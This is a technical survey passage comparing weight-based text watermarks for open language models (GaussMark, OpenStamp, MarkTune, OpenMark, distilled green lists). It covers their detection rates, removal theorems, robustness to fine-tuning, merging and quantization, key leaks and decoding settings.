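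The amount of noise also makes a large difference. At the noise level Bakshi and colleagues used in most of their tests, GaussMark detected 84.6% of texts from Llama 2. The rate fell to 45–55% only when they compared all the schemes at the same perplexity. They say the scheme is hard to set up because the owner has to find a suitable matrix and noise level for each model. But inexperience with tuning it does not fully explain the lower detection rates, since Block is also an author of *MarkTune*, where GaussMark reached 71.2%. On Mistral 7B, Bakshi and colleagues used the same layer and type of matrix as the original paper, with slightly more noise, and detected 74.6%.

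GaussMark's detector also loses some sensitivity in exchange for its exact false positive rate. The numerator of ψ approximates OpenStamp's likelihood ratio before averaging over the tokens. Dividing by the gradient's length makes the distribution known in advance but discards information about how strongly the noise affected the text. When Bakshi and colleagues applied their likelihood ratio to the same GaussMark texts, detection at a false positive rate of 0.1% rose from 73.7% to 92.2% for Llama 2 and from 34.9% to 56.6% for Mistral.

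The choice of detector also explains much of OpenStamp's advantage, most clearly on Python code. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, OpenStamp detected 92% of code from Llama 2 and 84% from Mistral. Detection of an ordinary green-list decoding watermark rose from under half to 92% and 87% when the detector used the likelihood ratio, as OpenStamp's does, instead of counting green tokens. Detection rates were 72% and 60% for noise added to the output biases, and 29% and 19% for GaussMark.

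Figures at a 0.1% false-positive rate may be unreliable because each test used only 500 human texts, alongside 500 marked ones. If the threshold was set from those human texts alone, it would depend almost entirely on the one or two highest scores, since 0.1% of 500 is half a text.

### What each detector costs

| Scheme | What the owner needs besides the text | Work per text | False positive rate |
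|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on output biases | One noise value per token | Addition only | Calculated |
| GaussMark and MarkTune | Noise for one matrix, original model | One forward and one backward pass | Calculated |
| OpenStamp | Both versions of the final matrix, rest of the model | One forward pass | Estimated from sample texts |

A forward pass runs the text through the model once, and a backward pass works back through the layers to find the gradient. *MarkTune* reports that GaussMark and MarkTune took 18 to 27 milliseconds to check a 200-token text, while the decoding-based detectors took 35 to 176 milliseconds. The decoding-based detectors were probably slower because of the software toolkit that ran them, since counting green tokens doesn't require a model. Memory is a more lasting problem for the weight-based methods. Checking 64 texts at once with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model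 took 108 gigabytes, and a much larger model would need several processors.

OpenStamp needs only one pass because the two versions of the model are identical up to the final matrix. In their main tests, Bakshi and colleagues ran the detector without the prompt, as did MarkTune. A teacher who has only the essay could therefore ask the developer to check it.

OpenStamp does not give a valid p-value. The likelihood ratio of unmarked text depends on who or what wrote it, so no single distribution covers human essays, news reports and the output of every other model. A threshold set on sample texts may therefore be unreliable for an unfamiliar kind of essay. GaussMark's evidence is weaker, but its strength can be calculated, which may make it more useful to a court or a university.

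The original final matrix must also stay private, since anyone with both versions could find the offset by subtraction. Bakshi and colleagues therefore state that the method does not suit models whose original weights are already public. The marked versions they released of four popular open models can only serve as demonstrations. In practice, the other three schemes also suit only unreleased models, because users who can download the unmarked original have no need to use the marked copy.

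### The unremovability theorem

Of these groups, only Christ and colleagues offer a proof about removal. They describe a game in which the owner watermarks a model and gives it to an adversary, who returns a changed version. The adversary wins if the detector no longer finds the watermark and the new biases are still close to the originals. They use distance from the original biases as a proxy for loss of quality.

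Let Δ be the owner's noise, u the adversary's change and n the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The detector that reads the weights then computes

Score = (Δ + u) · Δ = ‖Δ‖² + u · Δ

The first term is about ε²n. To remove the mark, the second term has to be negative and large enough to cancel most of the first, so u has to point away from Δ.

The proof assumes that the adversary doesn't know where that is. An adversary who has seen the marked biases considers the original ones to be normally distributed around them, with standard deviation ε for each token, so every direction is equally plausible. For any change u the adversary picks, u · Δ has mean 0 and standard deviation ε‖u‖, so u has to be very large before u · Δ is likely to cancel ε²n.

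Under the theorem, for a fixed ε, removing the mark takes a change of order n/√log n, while embedding it takes a change of order √n. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, these are about 15,000 and 224, a ratio of nearly 70. The ratio is only a rough guide because the theorem does not specify the constant factors.

A further theorem covers detection from text. It assumes enough distinct tokens, enough positions where the model has a real choice, and an adversary who changes only the output biases. Christ and colleagues argue that the last restriction matters little, because someone who removed the mark by changing other weights could use the resulting model to learn how to correct the biases alone. This is plausible, since comparing the marked model with a good unmarked one would show which tokens the marked one overuses, but they leave the proof to future work.

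In their experiments on OPT-6.7B, they added more random noise to the marked biases. When this noise was as large as the original noise, the text detector still found more than 80% of texts for ε of 0.6 or more. With twice as much noise and ε = 1, the quality grade fell to zero, while the detector still found at least half the texts. With five times as much, the model produced almost worthless, repetitive text for ε of 0.6 or more, and the mark often disappeared because so few distinct tokens were left. These results agree with the theorem, but they cover only the case it assumes, in which the attacker knows nothing about the direction of the mark.

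The assumption is hard to defend for most open models. Llama 2 and Mistral, for instance, compute their logits from the final matrix and the hidden state, with no output bias. *MarkTune* accordingly lists Christ and colleagues' scheme among those that require a change to the architecture. If the owner adds a bias layer to such a model, the numbers in the new layer are the key itself, because the original biases were zero. The adversary is no longer uncertain about the original biases, so the theorem does not apply.

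Even when a model has output biases, an adversary can know more than the theorem assumes, because ordinary human text is evidence of how often each word should appear. Bakshi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on web text weakened this mark and the others they tested. Christ and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem cannot cover an adversary who knows enough about good text to train a model independently.

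Distance is also an imperfect measure of quality. Adding 10 to every bias is a very large change by this measure, but it leaves every probability, and therefore the text, unchanged. This change would not remove the mark from the text, but it shows that a proof about distance is not automatically a proof about quality.

### A general impossibility result

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and others, 2023) reaches the opposite conclusion for a stronger adversary, and covers text watermarks in general, wherever the owner places them. It assumes that the adversary can judge whether a text is still a good response to its prompt, and can make changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving its quality. It also assumes that enough such changes can lead from one good response to a wide range of others. Under these assumptions, the paper proves that the adversary can obtain unmarked text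 of similar quality without knowing the key, so no watermark can guarantee that removing it will spoil the text.

The two results are compatible because Christ and colleagues limit what the adversary knows about good text, whereas Zhang and others assume an adversary who can recognise it. Block and colleagues note that attacks of this general kind usually take considerable resources, and that an adversary with enough resources could train an unmarked model instead.

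## What survives fine-tuning, pruning, quantization and merging

A text watermark in an open-weight model has to survive ordinary changes to the weights as well as deliberate attacks. In 2025, Gloaguen and colleagues proposed the first systematic test of this, and most later work follows their design.

### The benchmark on Llama 2 7B

Each test used a copy of Llama 2 7B that was watermarked with one scheme and whose weights were then changed in one way. The modified model wrote 100 continuations, each 200 tokens long, of news articles. The table shows the share of these texts that the detector identified as watermarked at a false positive rate of 5%. The last six rows are for fine-tuning, either full or with LoRA.

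| Change to the marked model | Distilled green list | Distilled secret list | GaussMark | Noise on output biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Quantization to 4 bits (NF4) | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Pruning of 50%, three methods | 0.98–1.00 | 0.76–0.89 | 0.91–0.97 | Not tested |
| Merge, 10% unmarked model | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Merge, 50% unmarked model | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.68 | 0.93 |
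| Merge, 70% unmarked model | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| Web text, 500 steps, LoRA | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Web text, 500 steps, full | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Web text, 2,500 steps, full | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Mathematics, 2,500 steps, LoRA | 0.99 | 0.47 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Mathematics, 500 steps, full | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Mathematics, 2,500 steps, full | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.66 | 0.51 |

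Pruning and quantization hardly weaken the watermarks. Merging weakens them a great deal once the unmarked model's share is large, and full fine-tuning on web text ruins every scheme within 500 steps. Those steps cover about 8 million tokens, roughly a twentieth of the 164 million that Gu and colleagues used to distil a watermark into a model.

Gloaguen and colleagues concede that a false positive rate of 5% is too high for practical use and say they chose it to suit the current strength of these watermarks. A detector that flagged 5% of texts at random would score 0.05 in every row, so 0.09 is close to no detection. With only 100 texts per cell, a rate near 0.50 is uncertain by about 0.10 in either direction, so small differences between schemes mean little.

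A weak mark can still identify a model if the owner has many of its texts. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning, the detector flagged 22 of 100 texts from the model with the distilled green list. If the true false positive rate is 5% and the texts are independent, unmarked text would produce 22 or more flags about 4 times in a billion. The distilled secret list produced 9 flags after 500 steps, and unmarked text would produce at least that many about 6% of the time. Fine-tuning therefore makes a green-list mark useless for judging a single essay well before it removes the evidence of ownership.

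### Compression tries to keep the model's outputs

Quantization and pruning are meant to shrink a model while keeping what it computes nearly the same. The more advanced methods measure the difference on sample text and adjust the remaining weights to reduce it. The watermark is part of what the model computes, so a method that preserves the model's next-token probabilities also preserves the watermark.

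Heavy compression damages the text before it removes the watermark. Pruning half the weights raised the perplexity of GaussMark's text from 7.5 to between 10.5 and 10.8, while detection stayed above 0.9. Gloaguen and colleagues did not test pruning above 50% or quantization below 4 bits because the text became too poor to use.

Later tests at a stricter false positive rate of 1% gave mostly similar results. Bakshi and colleagues quantized models with four kinds of watermark to 8 and 4 bits, and no detection rate fell by more than about four percentage points. Xue and colleagues found larger losses on Llama 3 8B. One common 8-bit method lowered detection of a distilled green list from 0.83 to 0.73 and of OpenMark from 0.92 to 0.77, while another 8-bit method caused smaller losses. Quantization can therefore make a barely detectable watermark noticeably less reliable without removing it.

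### Ordinary text pulls against the mark

Unlike compression, fine-tuning is meant to make the model's probabilities match those of the new text. If that text is unmarked, the watermark is one of the mismatches that training corrects.

Detection of the distilled green list fell from 0.99 to 0.35 in the first 500 training steps but only to 0.22 in the next 2,000. A shrinking gradient would explain the slowdown. When a green word and a non-green word fit equally well, a model that has learned to add 2 to the green word's logit picks it 88% of the time, while human writers, who don't know the list, use it 50% of the time. In ordinary next-token training, the slope of the loss with respect to a token's logit is the model's probability minus the token's actual frequency, here 0.88 − 0.50 = 0.38, so each step lowers the green logit on average. Once the boost has shrunk to 0.5, the model picks the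 green word 62% of the time and the slope is only 0.12.

Fine-tuning mostly leaves trigger-based watermarks intact because the new training data almost never contains the secret input. A text watermark affects nearly every word the model generates, so almost every sentence of new data weakens it.

To test this explanation, Xue and colleagues fine-tuned a watermarked Llama 3 8B on three kinds of text. Detection collapsed after training on ordinary text but held up after training on watermarked text. It dropped sharply after training on text generated with the watermark's token preferences reversed, so that disfavoured tokens dominated. They conclude that disfavoured tokens in the training data are the main cause of the loss.

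They also measured how far an ordinary fine-tuning update points in the direction that would erase the mark. After 300 steps on mathematics, the cosine between the two directions was 0.0048, where 1 would mean the same direction. Nearly all of the update pointed in other directions, but the overlap was still about 440 times as large as for a random direction. That comparison makes the overlap seem a little more significant than it is, since two updates to the same model are likely to have more in common than either has with a random direction.

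Another possible explanation is that the mark survives in a form the old detector misses. To check, Xue and colleagues retrained OpenMark's detector on the modified models. At a false positive rate of 1%, retraining raised the detection rate from 0.28 to 0.34 after an even merge and from 0.17 to 0.29 after 1,500 steps of fine-tuning. The rate had been 0.92 before the model was modified, so most of the signal was gone.

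Removing the watermark by fine-tuning doesn't make the model's text worse. In the benchmark, perplexity for the distilled green list fell from 6.6 to 5.7 after 500 steps of full fine-tuning on web text, because the watermark had distorted the model's word choices and training removed the distortion. An owner therefore can't rely on a loss of quality to deter this kind of removal.

LoRA does less harm than full fine-tuning partly because it changes less. In the benchmark, LoRA modified only the attention layers, which contain neither the output biases nor the matrix that holds GaussMark's noise, so training could counteract those marks only indirectly. Noise on the output biases did particularly well at first, scoring 0.94 after 500 steps on web text, but its score fell to 0.62 after 2,500.

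Bakshi and colleagues applied LoRA more widely, including to the final matrix, which holds OpenStamp's mark. They trained on about 60 million tokens of web text and checked detection every 500 steps. All the marks weakened on both Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, but OpenStamp remained easier to detect than a distilled green list, GaussMark or noise added to the output biases.

They also replaced OpenStamp's final matrix with random numbers and retrained only that matrix. After 800 million tokens, perplexity was still 352, compared with 15 for the marked model. They take this as a sign that removing the watermark takes a lot of compute. But the test discards everything the original matrix had learned, so it is weak evidence of how much training someone would need if they started from the downloaded matrix.

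### Merging with the unmarked original

The benchmark merges models by spherical interpolation, usually called SLERP. If Ω is the angle between the two sets of weights and t is the unmarked model's share, the merged weights are

θ(merged) = [sin((1 − t)Ω) / sin Ω] · θ(marked) + [sin(tΩ) / sin Ω] · θ(original)

When two sets of weights are nearly identical, Ω is close to zero and the formula gives almost a plain average, so an even merge keeps about half of each change that distillation made.

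Noise on the output biases is a special case because Llama 2 has no output biases. The original model's biases therefore count as a zero vector, which has no direction, so Gloaguen and colleagues set Ω to 90 degrees. The share of the noise that survives is then sin((1 − t) · 90°). For an even merge this is sin 45°, or about 71%, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.6 shrinks to about 0.42.

This favourable treatment doesn't fully explain the scheme's lead. When the unmarked share was 70%, only 45% of the noise remained, and the detector still caught 83% of the texts. An ordinary average that kept 50% of the noise would presumably give a detection rate between 83% and 93%, well above GaussMark's 68% and the distilled green list's 50%. Even so, the scheme has little practical value, because a user can switch off the bias layer, which the architecture doesn't need.

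Figures for the same kind of merge were lower in other models. Xue and colleagues report 0.30 instead of 0.50 for a distilled green list in Llama 3 8B, again at a false positive rate of 5%. Scharff and colleagues found that GaussMark fell from about 89% to about 34% in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, at a stricter false positive rate of 1%.

Merging a marked model with its unmarked original is also unusual, because someone who has the original doesn't need the marked version. Gloaguen and colleagues chose this merge because it is easy to reproduce and harsher than normal practice. People usually merge models derived from one released model, so if the owner released only a marked version, every model in the merge derives from it.

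### The mark fades most where the new data lies

The benchmark measures detection on news, where more of the watermark remained after fine-tuning on mathematics than after fine-tuning on web text. But when Gloaguen and colleagues examined 200-token answers to mathematics questions, none of the watermarks survived mathematics training. They point out that someone who trains a model for mathematics will mostly use it for mathematics, so most of the text it produces in practice would carry no usable watermark.

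Much as with triggers, training on one kind of text affects how the model handles another mainly to the extent that both rely on the same weights. Training on mathematics corrects the model's word choices in mathematical contexts and has a weaker, indirect effect on how it continues a news story. *Mark Your LLM* found the same pattern across languages.

Scharff and colleagues provide a direct comparison. They distilled a green-list mark into Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on a mixture of English, German, mathematics and code, and then fine-tuned it for German, mathematics or French. These are the percentages of texts that the detector caught at a false positive rate of 1%:

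| Model | English text | German text | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked, before fine-tuning | 98.7 | 98.8 | 95.8 |
| Fine-tuned on German | 35.4 | 14.0 | 25.0 |
| Fine-tuned on mathematics | 34.9 | 41.4 | 21.4 |
| Fine-tuned on French | 52.0 | 42.2 | 21.0 |

The effect is clear for German text, where detection fell to 14.0% after German training but stayed above 40% after French or mathematics training. The evidence is much weaker for mathematics, where French training reduced detection as much as mathematics training did. Mathematical text leaves little choice of words, so any weakening of the watermark probably shows up there first. Protection for other domains is also limited, since even English text was detectable only about a third of the time after German training.

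Instruction tuning produced a similar split for OpenStamp. Bakshi and colleagues fine-tuned marked Llama 2 7B models on the Alpaca instructions with LoRA, then tested them on news and on answers to new instructions:

| Scheme | TPR at 1% FPR, news | TPR at 1% FPR, instruction answers |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled green list | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| GaussMark | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Noise on output biases | 0.97 | 0.71 |
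| OpenStamp | 1.00 | 0.70 |

On Mistral 7B, OpenStamp's rates were 0.998 and 0.45, and the output-bias scheme's were 0.94 and 0.59.

Two features of the test affect how to read these numbers. In this experiment, LoRA changed the attention and feed-forward layers but not the final layer, where the two best schemes keep their marks. Training all the weights would change the final layer too. The table also compares instruction answers with news after tuning, not instruction answers before and after tuning. Instruction answers may offer fewer word choices than news, which would explain part of the gap without any forgetting.

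### More distillation and better-placed distillation

Training a distilled mark in for longer can make it last. Gloaguen and colleagues tested this on three versions of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. For the standard version, they added the mark to a finished model by training it on about 40 million tokens. For the long version, they trained the same finished model on about 9 billion tokens. The third version started from random weights and learned language from the watermarked teacher's probabilities, also over about 9 billion tokens. They then fine-tuned each version and measured detection on 1,000 texts at a false positive rate of 1%.

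| Fine-tuning | Standard | Long | From random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Web text, 500 steps | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Web text, 2,500 steps | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Mathematics, 500 steps | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics, 2,500 steps | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.91 |

More training clearly helped the mark survive, and the version trained from random weights kept its mark best when the new data came from a narrow domain. Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that a model which has never seen unmarked text learns to drop the mark only for the new task, because it has no earlier unmarked behavior to return to. The experiment doesn't test this hypothesis separately.

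The gains level off, however. In a further experiment, the version trained for about 1.4 billion tokens was more durable than the standard one and up to ten percentage points more durable than versions trained for longer. After about 80,000 steps, or some 5 billion tokens, extra training made almost no difference. Watermarking a large model during pre-training would be expensive, and training on web text would still weaken the mark.

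Xue and colleagues saw steadier gains over a much smaller range. When they raised OpenMark's distillation data from 32 million to 160 million tokens, the detection rate at a 5% false positive rate rose from 0.49 to 0.69 after an even merge, and from 0.29 to 0.72 after 1,500 steps of mathematics training. Perplexity rose from 4.0 to 5.3 over the same range, so text quality fell somewhat as the watermark became more durable.

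Another idea is to keep the mark out of the weights that fine-tuning tends to use. Gloaguen and colleagues distilled a green list into the original weights θ0 to get θ1, then fine-tuned on web text until the mark was gone, which gave θ2. They selected the weights for which

|θ1 − θ0| > |θ2 − θ0|

and distilled the mark again, from the start, into those weights only. If a weight began at 0.050, moved to 0.053 during distillation and returned to 0.051 during fine-tuning, it meets the condition. If it moved on to 0.055, it doesn't, because fine-tuning used it to counteract the mark.

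The selection raised detection from 0.75 to 0.87 after 500 steps of full mathematics training. After an even merge, it raised detection from 0.50 to 0.59, which is within the uncertainty of the test. It made no difference after full fine-tuning on web text, even though the same data had guided the selection. This version was only slightly more durable, and its perplexity was much higher, at 9.1 instead of 6.6.

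### OpenMark's training against forgetting

OpenMark's co-trained rule makes the mark easier to learn. A second component of the method tries to make it harder to forget. Xue and colleagues create anti-watermarked text by reversing the rule's preferences, and define L(anti) as the student's divergence from a teacher with those reversed preferences. A low L(anti) means that the student has moved towards the opposite of the mark. The student then minimises

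L = L(sim) + β · [L(anti at θ) − L(anti at θ − α · g)]

L(sim) is the ordinary distillation loss, and g is the gradient of L(anti), scaled to length 1. The shifted weights θ − α · g simulate one step of the fine-tuning that would erase the mark fastest. The bracket measures how much closer that step would bring the student to the reversed teacher. Training reduces this difference so that a user's updates in the same direction damage the mark less. In the main tests, α is 0.1 and β is 5.

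The next table compares OpenMark with three distilled marks in Llama 3 8B, at a false positive rate of 5%. Every fine-tuning run updated all the weights.

| Change | Secret list | Green list | Green list in selected weights | OpenMark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Even merge with unmarked model | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| Mathematics, 300 steps | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
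| Mathematics, 1,500 steps | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Code, 300 steps | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Code, 1,500 steps | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.39 |

OpenMark scores highest in every row, though it also starts with the strongest mark. After 1,500 steps of mathematics training, it misses almost two thirds of the texts, and at a false positive rate of 1% its detection rate is 0.17. These tests again measure detection in general web text, so detection in the model's mathematics answers could be even lower.

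The penalty accounts for only part of the lead. OpenMark without the penalty had an AUC of 0.82 after an even merge, compared with 0.79 for the earlier method. Adding the penalty raised the AUC to 0.87 and barely changed perplexity, which went from 4.18 to 4.22. Higher settings gave worse results, with the AUC after merging falling to 0.79 at α = 5. Xue and colleagues compared OpenMark with and without the penalty after merging, but not after fine-tuning, which is the change the penalty simulates.

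OpenMark's relative advantage over the green list in selected weights grew from 2.8% after 300 steps of fine-tuning on Alpaca to 16.5% after 1,500 steps. By then, OpenMark detected 16.9% of texts at a false positive rate of 1%. The paper's theoretical analysis shows only that the penalty limits the damage from sufficiently small changes to the weights, provided that training has made the loss flatter. The paper acknowledges that no mark in the weights can survive unlimited modification.

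### Merge-adversarial training

Scharff and colleagues apply a related idea to merging. Their method, published in July 2026, simulates a merge at every training step:

1. The owner draws a random share α between 0.1 and 1.
2. The owner combines the current student θ with the frozen original θ0, giving θ(M) = αθ + (1 − α)θ0.
3. The merged model reads a training text, and the loss measures how far its probabilities are from the watermarked teacher's.
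4. The owner updates only the student, θ, to reduce that loss.

Summed over all positions in the text, the loss is

L = Σ KL(p_teacher ‖ p_θ(M))

Ordinary distillation is the special case in which α is always 1. Suppose a green word and its only alternative are equally likely until the teacher adds 2.3 to the green word's logit. The teacher then picks the green word 91% of the time. If an even merge halves the student's boost, the merged model picks it only 76% of the time. The new loss penalises that shortfall. It also penalises a student whose boost exceeds the teacher's when α is 1, so the owner can't solve the problem just by making the mark stronger.

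In a trial on Llama 3.2 1B, a student that always trained with α = 0.3 did worse than one that trained on random shares at every merge ratio tested, including 0.3. At an even merge, the detector caught 40.0% of the fixed-share student's texts, compared with 59.7% for the random-share student, and perplexity was 9.35 compared with 6.25. The teacher in the main version also boosts only the 100 most likely tokens, which keeps perplexity lower.

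Earlier studies merged marked models only with their unmarked originals. Scharff and colleagues added merges that users make in practice. Some combine two fine-tuned descendants of the marked model to get the skills of both. Others combine a fine-tuned descendant with the marked model itself to recover abilities that fine-tuning had weakened. Longer chains merge the result again with a third model. The team also tested merges with unmarked models from other groups, such as Tulu and FuseChat.

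Merging the mathematics and German descendants shows the benefit most clearly. The table gives detection rates in percent for an even spherical merge, at a false positive rate of 1%. The "best parent" columns give the higher of the two descendants' detection rates before merging.

| Text | Ordinary distillation, best parent | Ordinary distillation, merged | Merge-adversarial, best parent | Merge-adversarial, merged |
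|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 35.4 | 34.8 | 36.1 | 47.0 |
| German | 41.4 | 21.6 | 39.8 | 70.4 |
| Mathematics | 25.0 | 8.3 | 28.5 | 53.0 |

With merge-adversarial training, the merged model carries a clearer mark than either parent, probably because each parent lost the mark in a different way and averaging dilutes both kinds of damage. Averaging also dilutes what remains of the original mark, but the student has learned to express it at reduced strength. Under spherical merging, Scharff and colleagues report gains over ordinary distillation of 25 percentage points on average and up to 51.

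The method also worked for merges not used in training, including TIES. In an even TIES merge of the two descendants, detection on German text rose from 53.6% to 78.0%. For models distilled from Gumbel sampling and the secret-list scheme, then merged evenly with the unmarked original, detection was about 7% and about 2% with ordinary distillation. Merge-adversarial training raised these rates to about 88% and about 87%. On Qwen2.5-3B, with the same settings, detection of a green list rose less, from 27.4% to 44.8%.

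Before merging, the two kinds of student were about equally good. With the new method, perplexity was slightly higher for English (5.69 against 5.39) and lower for French, while scores on knowledge and reasoning tests were nearly the same. Both students had English perplexity well above the unmarked model's 3.81. Training with the new method took about 6 hours on eight GPUs instead of 4 hours on four, or three times as much GPU time.

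The merge-adversarial version has no clear advantage when the model is fine-tuned without merging. After German training, the detector identified 33.8% of English texts from the merge-adversarial version and 35.4% from the ordinary one. After mathematics training, it identified 36.1% and 34.9%, respectively. An owner who wants a mark that survives both merging and fine-tuning would need to prepare it for both, and nobody has yet combined this method with OpenMark's penalty.

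In the study, a single merge with the unmarked original gave lower detection than a chain of realistic merges in 93% of the comparisons in which the marked base model had the same final share. An owner can therefore use a single merge as an easy and usually pessimistic estimate of detection after realistic merging. This doesn't work for TIES, where merging with the original damages the watermark less than the realistic chain does.

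### Untested models and training methods

The largest models in these experiments have about 8 billion parameters, and the most detailed benchmark uses Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model. Larger models might have more capacity to keep a watermark while learning new skills, but their lower entropy makes the signal weaker to begin with. Gloaguen and colleagues say it is unclear how far their GPT-2 results apply to larger, more capable models.

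Long reinforcement learning is the most important training method missing from the tests. Gloaguen and colleagues left it out because it was much less common than ordinary fine-tuning for open models at the time. Its effect on the watermark is hard to predict. The model learns from its own watermarked text, so the training doesn't move it towards unmarked human writing as training on web text does. But a reward for correct answers can make the model more certain of each word, which would weaken any text watermark.

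Scharff and colleagues didn't test merging with DARE or with methods that search automatically for the best combination. They tested at most three rounds of merging, while popular community models can have gone through more.

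## What owners can control and what users can avoid without editing the weights

Even if a watermark survives every change to the weights, its owner may be unable to correct mistakes such as making the mark too strong, using one key for everybody or losing the key. The remedy depends on whether the watermark is in a decoder on the owner's servers or in files that other people have downloaded.

### Before release, at each request and after release

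Before release, most text watermarks give an owner a similar range of choices. Bakshi and colleagues adjust OpenStamp's strength through γ, the share of green tokens, and δ, the size of the boost, just as the owner of a green-list decoder would. With GaussMark, the owner changes the amount of noise. The main difference is that a released file keeps the same setting for poems, contracts and Python code, whereas a service can lower δ for code or switch the watermark off for one customer between two requests. OpenAI already varies its watermark by customer, letting API customers outside the EU opt in.

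The owner of a weight-marked model can get some of this flexibility by running an unmarked copy on the same servers and choosing which copy answers each request. This doesn't work for downloads, because anyone who wants to avoid the mark would pick the unmarked file. Putting the mark in the quantization gap doesn't let the owner turn it on or off either, since whoever runs the model chooses the numerical format.

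After release, a service still fully controls how it generates future text, while the owner of an open-weight model controls only the detector. The owner can raise the detector's threshold, restrict who may use it or replace it with a better one, but cannot strengthen, weaken or remove the mark in copies that people already have. Deleting the download page doesn't affect those copies or the models people have made from them. Gloaguen and colleagues cite almost 200,000 models on Hugging Face, with over 200 million downloads, as evidence of how commonly people share edited versions.

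An owner can therefore withdraw a weight-based text watermark only by shutting down the detector. The downloaded models would still produce marked text, with whatever loss of quality the mark causes, but nobody could check text for the mark.

### A different mark for each recipient

A service that watermarks text during decoding can give every customer a separate key, which the decoder looks up at each request. For marks in the weights, the work required depends on the design. Storing an identifier in the order of a model's units takes seconds, and GaussMark needs only new random noise. A distilled watermark needs a new training run for each key, and MarkTune's reinforcement learning takes 8 to 13.5 hours.

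A detector rarely flags text that was marked with a different key. When *MarkTune* tested marked text with ten wrong keys, the detector flagged between 0.8% and 1.4% of the texts for each key, close to the intended false positive rate of 1%. This is because each key is a list of more than ten million random numbers, and two such lists are almost always nearly orthogonal.

Testing a text against many keys does raise the risk of a false match. With 100 independent keys and a false positive rate of 1% for each, an unmarked text has a 63% chance of matching at least one. To bring the overall rate back to about 1%, the owner has to allow each key only 1 false match in 10,000 texts. These are the detection rates for Qwen3-4B-Base at the two thresholds:

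| Watermark | 1 false match in 100 | 1 false match in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Green-list decoder, δ = 1 | 96.4% | 80.6% |
| MarkTune | 96.4% | 80.0% |
| GaussMark | 78.8% | 48.4% |
| Distilled green list | 76.2% | 30.2% |

The loss affects both services and open-weight models. A service can reduce it by first checking its own records to narrow down which customers might have produced the text.

### A key leaks a month after release

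Suppose an employee accidentally publishes the secret key a month after a model's release. If a decoder on the owner's servers adds the watermark, the owner can change the key, starting with the next response. The detector still needs the old key to recognise the first month's text. But anyone with that key can now write text that matches it, so a match is good evidence only for text that can be shown to predate the leak.

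Downloaded copies keep the old key permanently. The owner can publish a new version with a new key, but nobody has to switch to it. What the leak gives away depends on the design:

| Design | What the leak reveals | What a new key requires |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding-based, on a service | The rule for favoured tokens | A new setting on the server |
| Trigger-based | The secret inputs and replies | A short fine-tuning run and a new release |
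| Signature in the parameters | Where or how the model stores the signature | A new signature and a new release |
| Message in the quantization gap | Nothing, unless the message needs a secret input | More training and a new release |
| Distilled text watermark | The rule for favoured tokens | Another distillation and a new release |
| GaussMark or noise on output biases | The noise, and with it the unmarked weights | New noise and a new release |
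| OpenStamp | The green lists | A new offset and a new release |

A leaked key does the most damage to the two noise-based schemes. Their key is the exact difference between the marked and unmarked weights, so anyone who has the marked model can subtract the key to recover the unmarked one. MarkTune's key alone would not allow this, because reinforcement learning changes the weights further after the owner adds the noise. OpenStamp's seed reveals which tokens each list favours but not the matrices that determine when each list applies.

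Owners of trigger-based watermarks can prepare for a leak by planting several independent sets of secret inputs, since the sets that remain secret still work. A leaked signature key makes the signature easier to damage, but if the owner deposited the key with a third party before release, the deposit record still supports the claim to any copy whose signature is intact. Owners of open-weight models with text watermarks can do little in advance beyond using a new key for each version, so that one leak doesn't compromise every version.

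### Temperature and other decoding settings

Users of an open-weight model can choose any decoder, which is enough to avoid a watermark that the decoder adds. A weight-based text watermark is already in the logits, so an ordinary decoder can only make it stronger or weaker. The most common setting is the temperature τ, which divides every logit before the softmax step:

p(k) = exp(l(k) / τ) / Σ exp(l(i) / τ)

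Dividing the logits by the temperature τ also rescales the watermark. If two words are equally likely and the watermark adds 1 to the logit of one of them, the model picks that word 73% of the time at τ = 1 and 88% at τ = 0.5. As τ approaches zero, this share approaches 100%.

The effect reverses when one word is clearly more likely. If the favoured word starts 3 logits behind, the mark raises its probability from 4.7% to 11.9% at τ = 1, but only from 0.2% to 1.8% at τ = 0.5. At a temperature of zero, the model never picks it. A low temperature therefore concentrates the evidence in positions where two words are nearly tied, so its overall effect depends on how common those positions are.

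*MarkTune* measured the effect on 200-token news texts from Qwen3-4B-Base. Nucleus sampling draws only from the most likely tokens that together make up a set share of the probability, here 90%. Top-k sampling draws from a fixed number of the most likely tokens, here 50.

| Decoding setting | TPR at 1% FPR | Perplexity | Repeated three-token sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 0.5 | 94.2% | 3.91 | 7% |
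| τ = 0.7 (default) | 96.4% | 5.04 | 3% |
| τ = 1.0 | 98.2% | 12.36 | 1% |
| τ = 0.7, nucleus sampling | 95.2% | 4.20 | 4% |
| τ = 0.7, top-k sampling | 94.4% | 4.98 | 3% |

None of these settings hides the mark. With 500 texts per setting, most of the differences in detection are small enough to be due to chance, though detection seems to rise from the lowest temperature to the highest.

These tests did not include temperature zero (greedy decoding). Gu and colleagues tested it on distilled models, and their distilled Gumbel watermark became easier to detect. It is unclear whether the same holds for GaussMark, MarkTune or OpenStamp.

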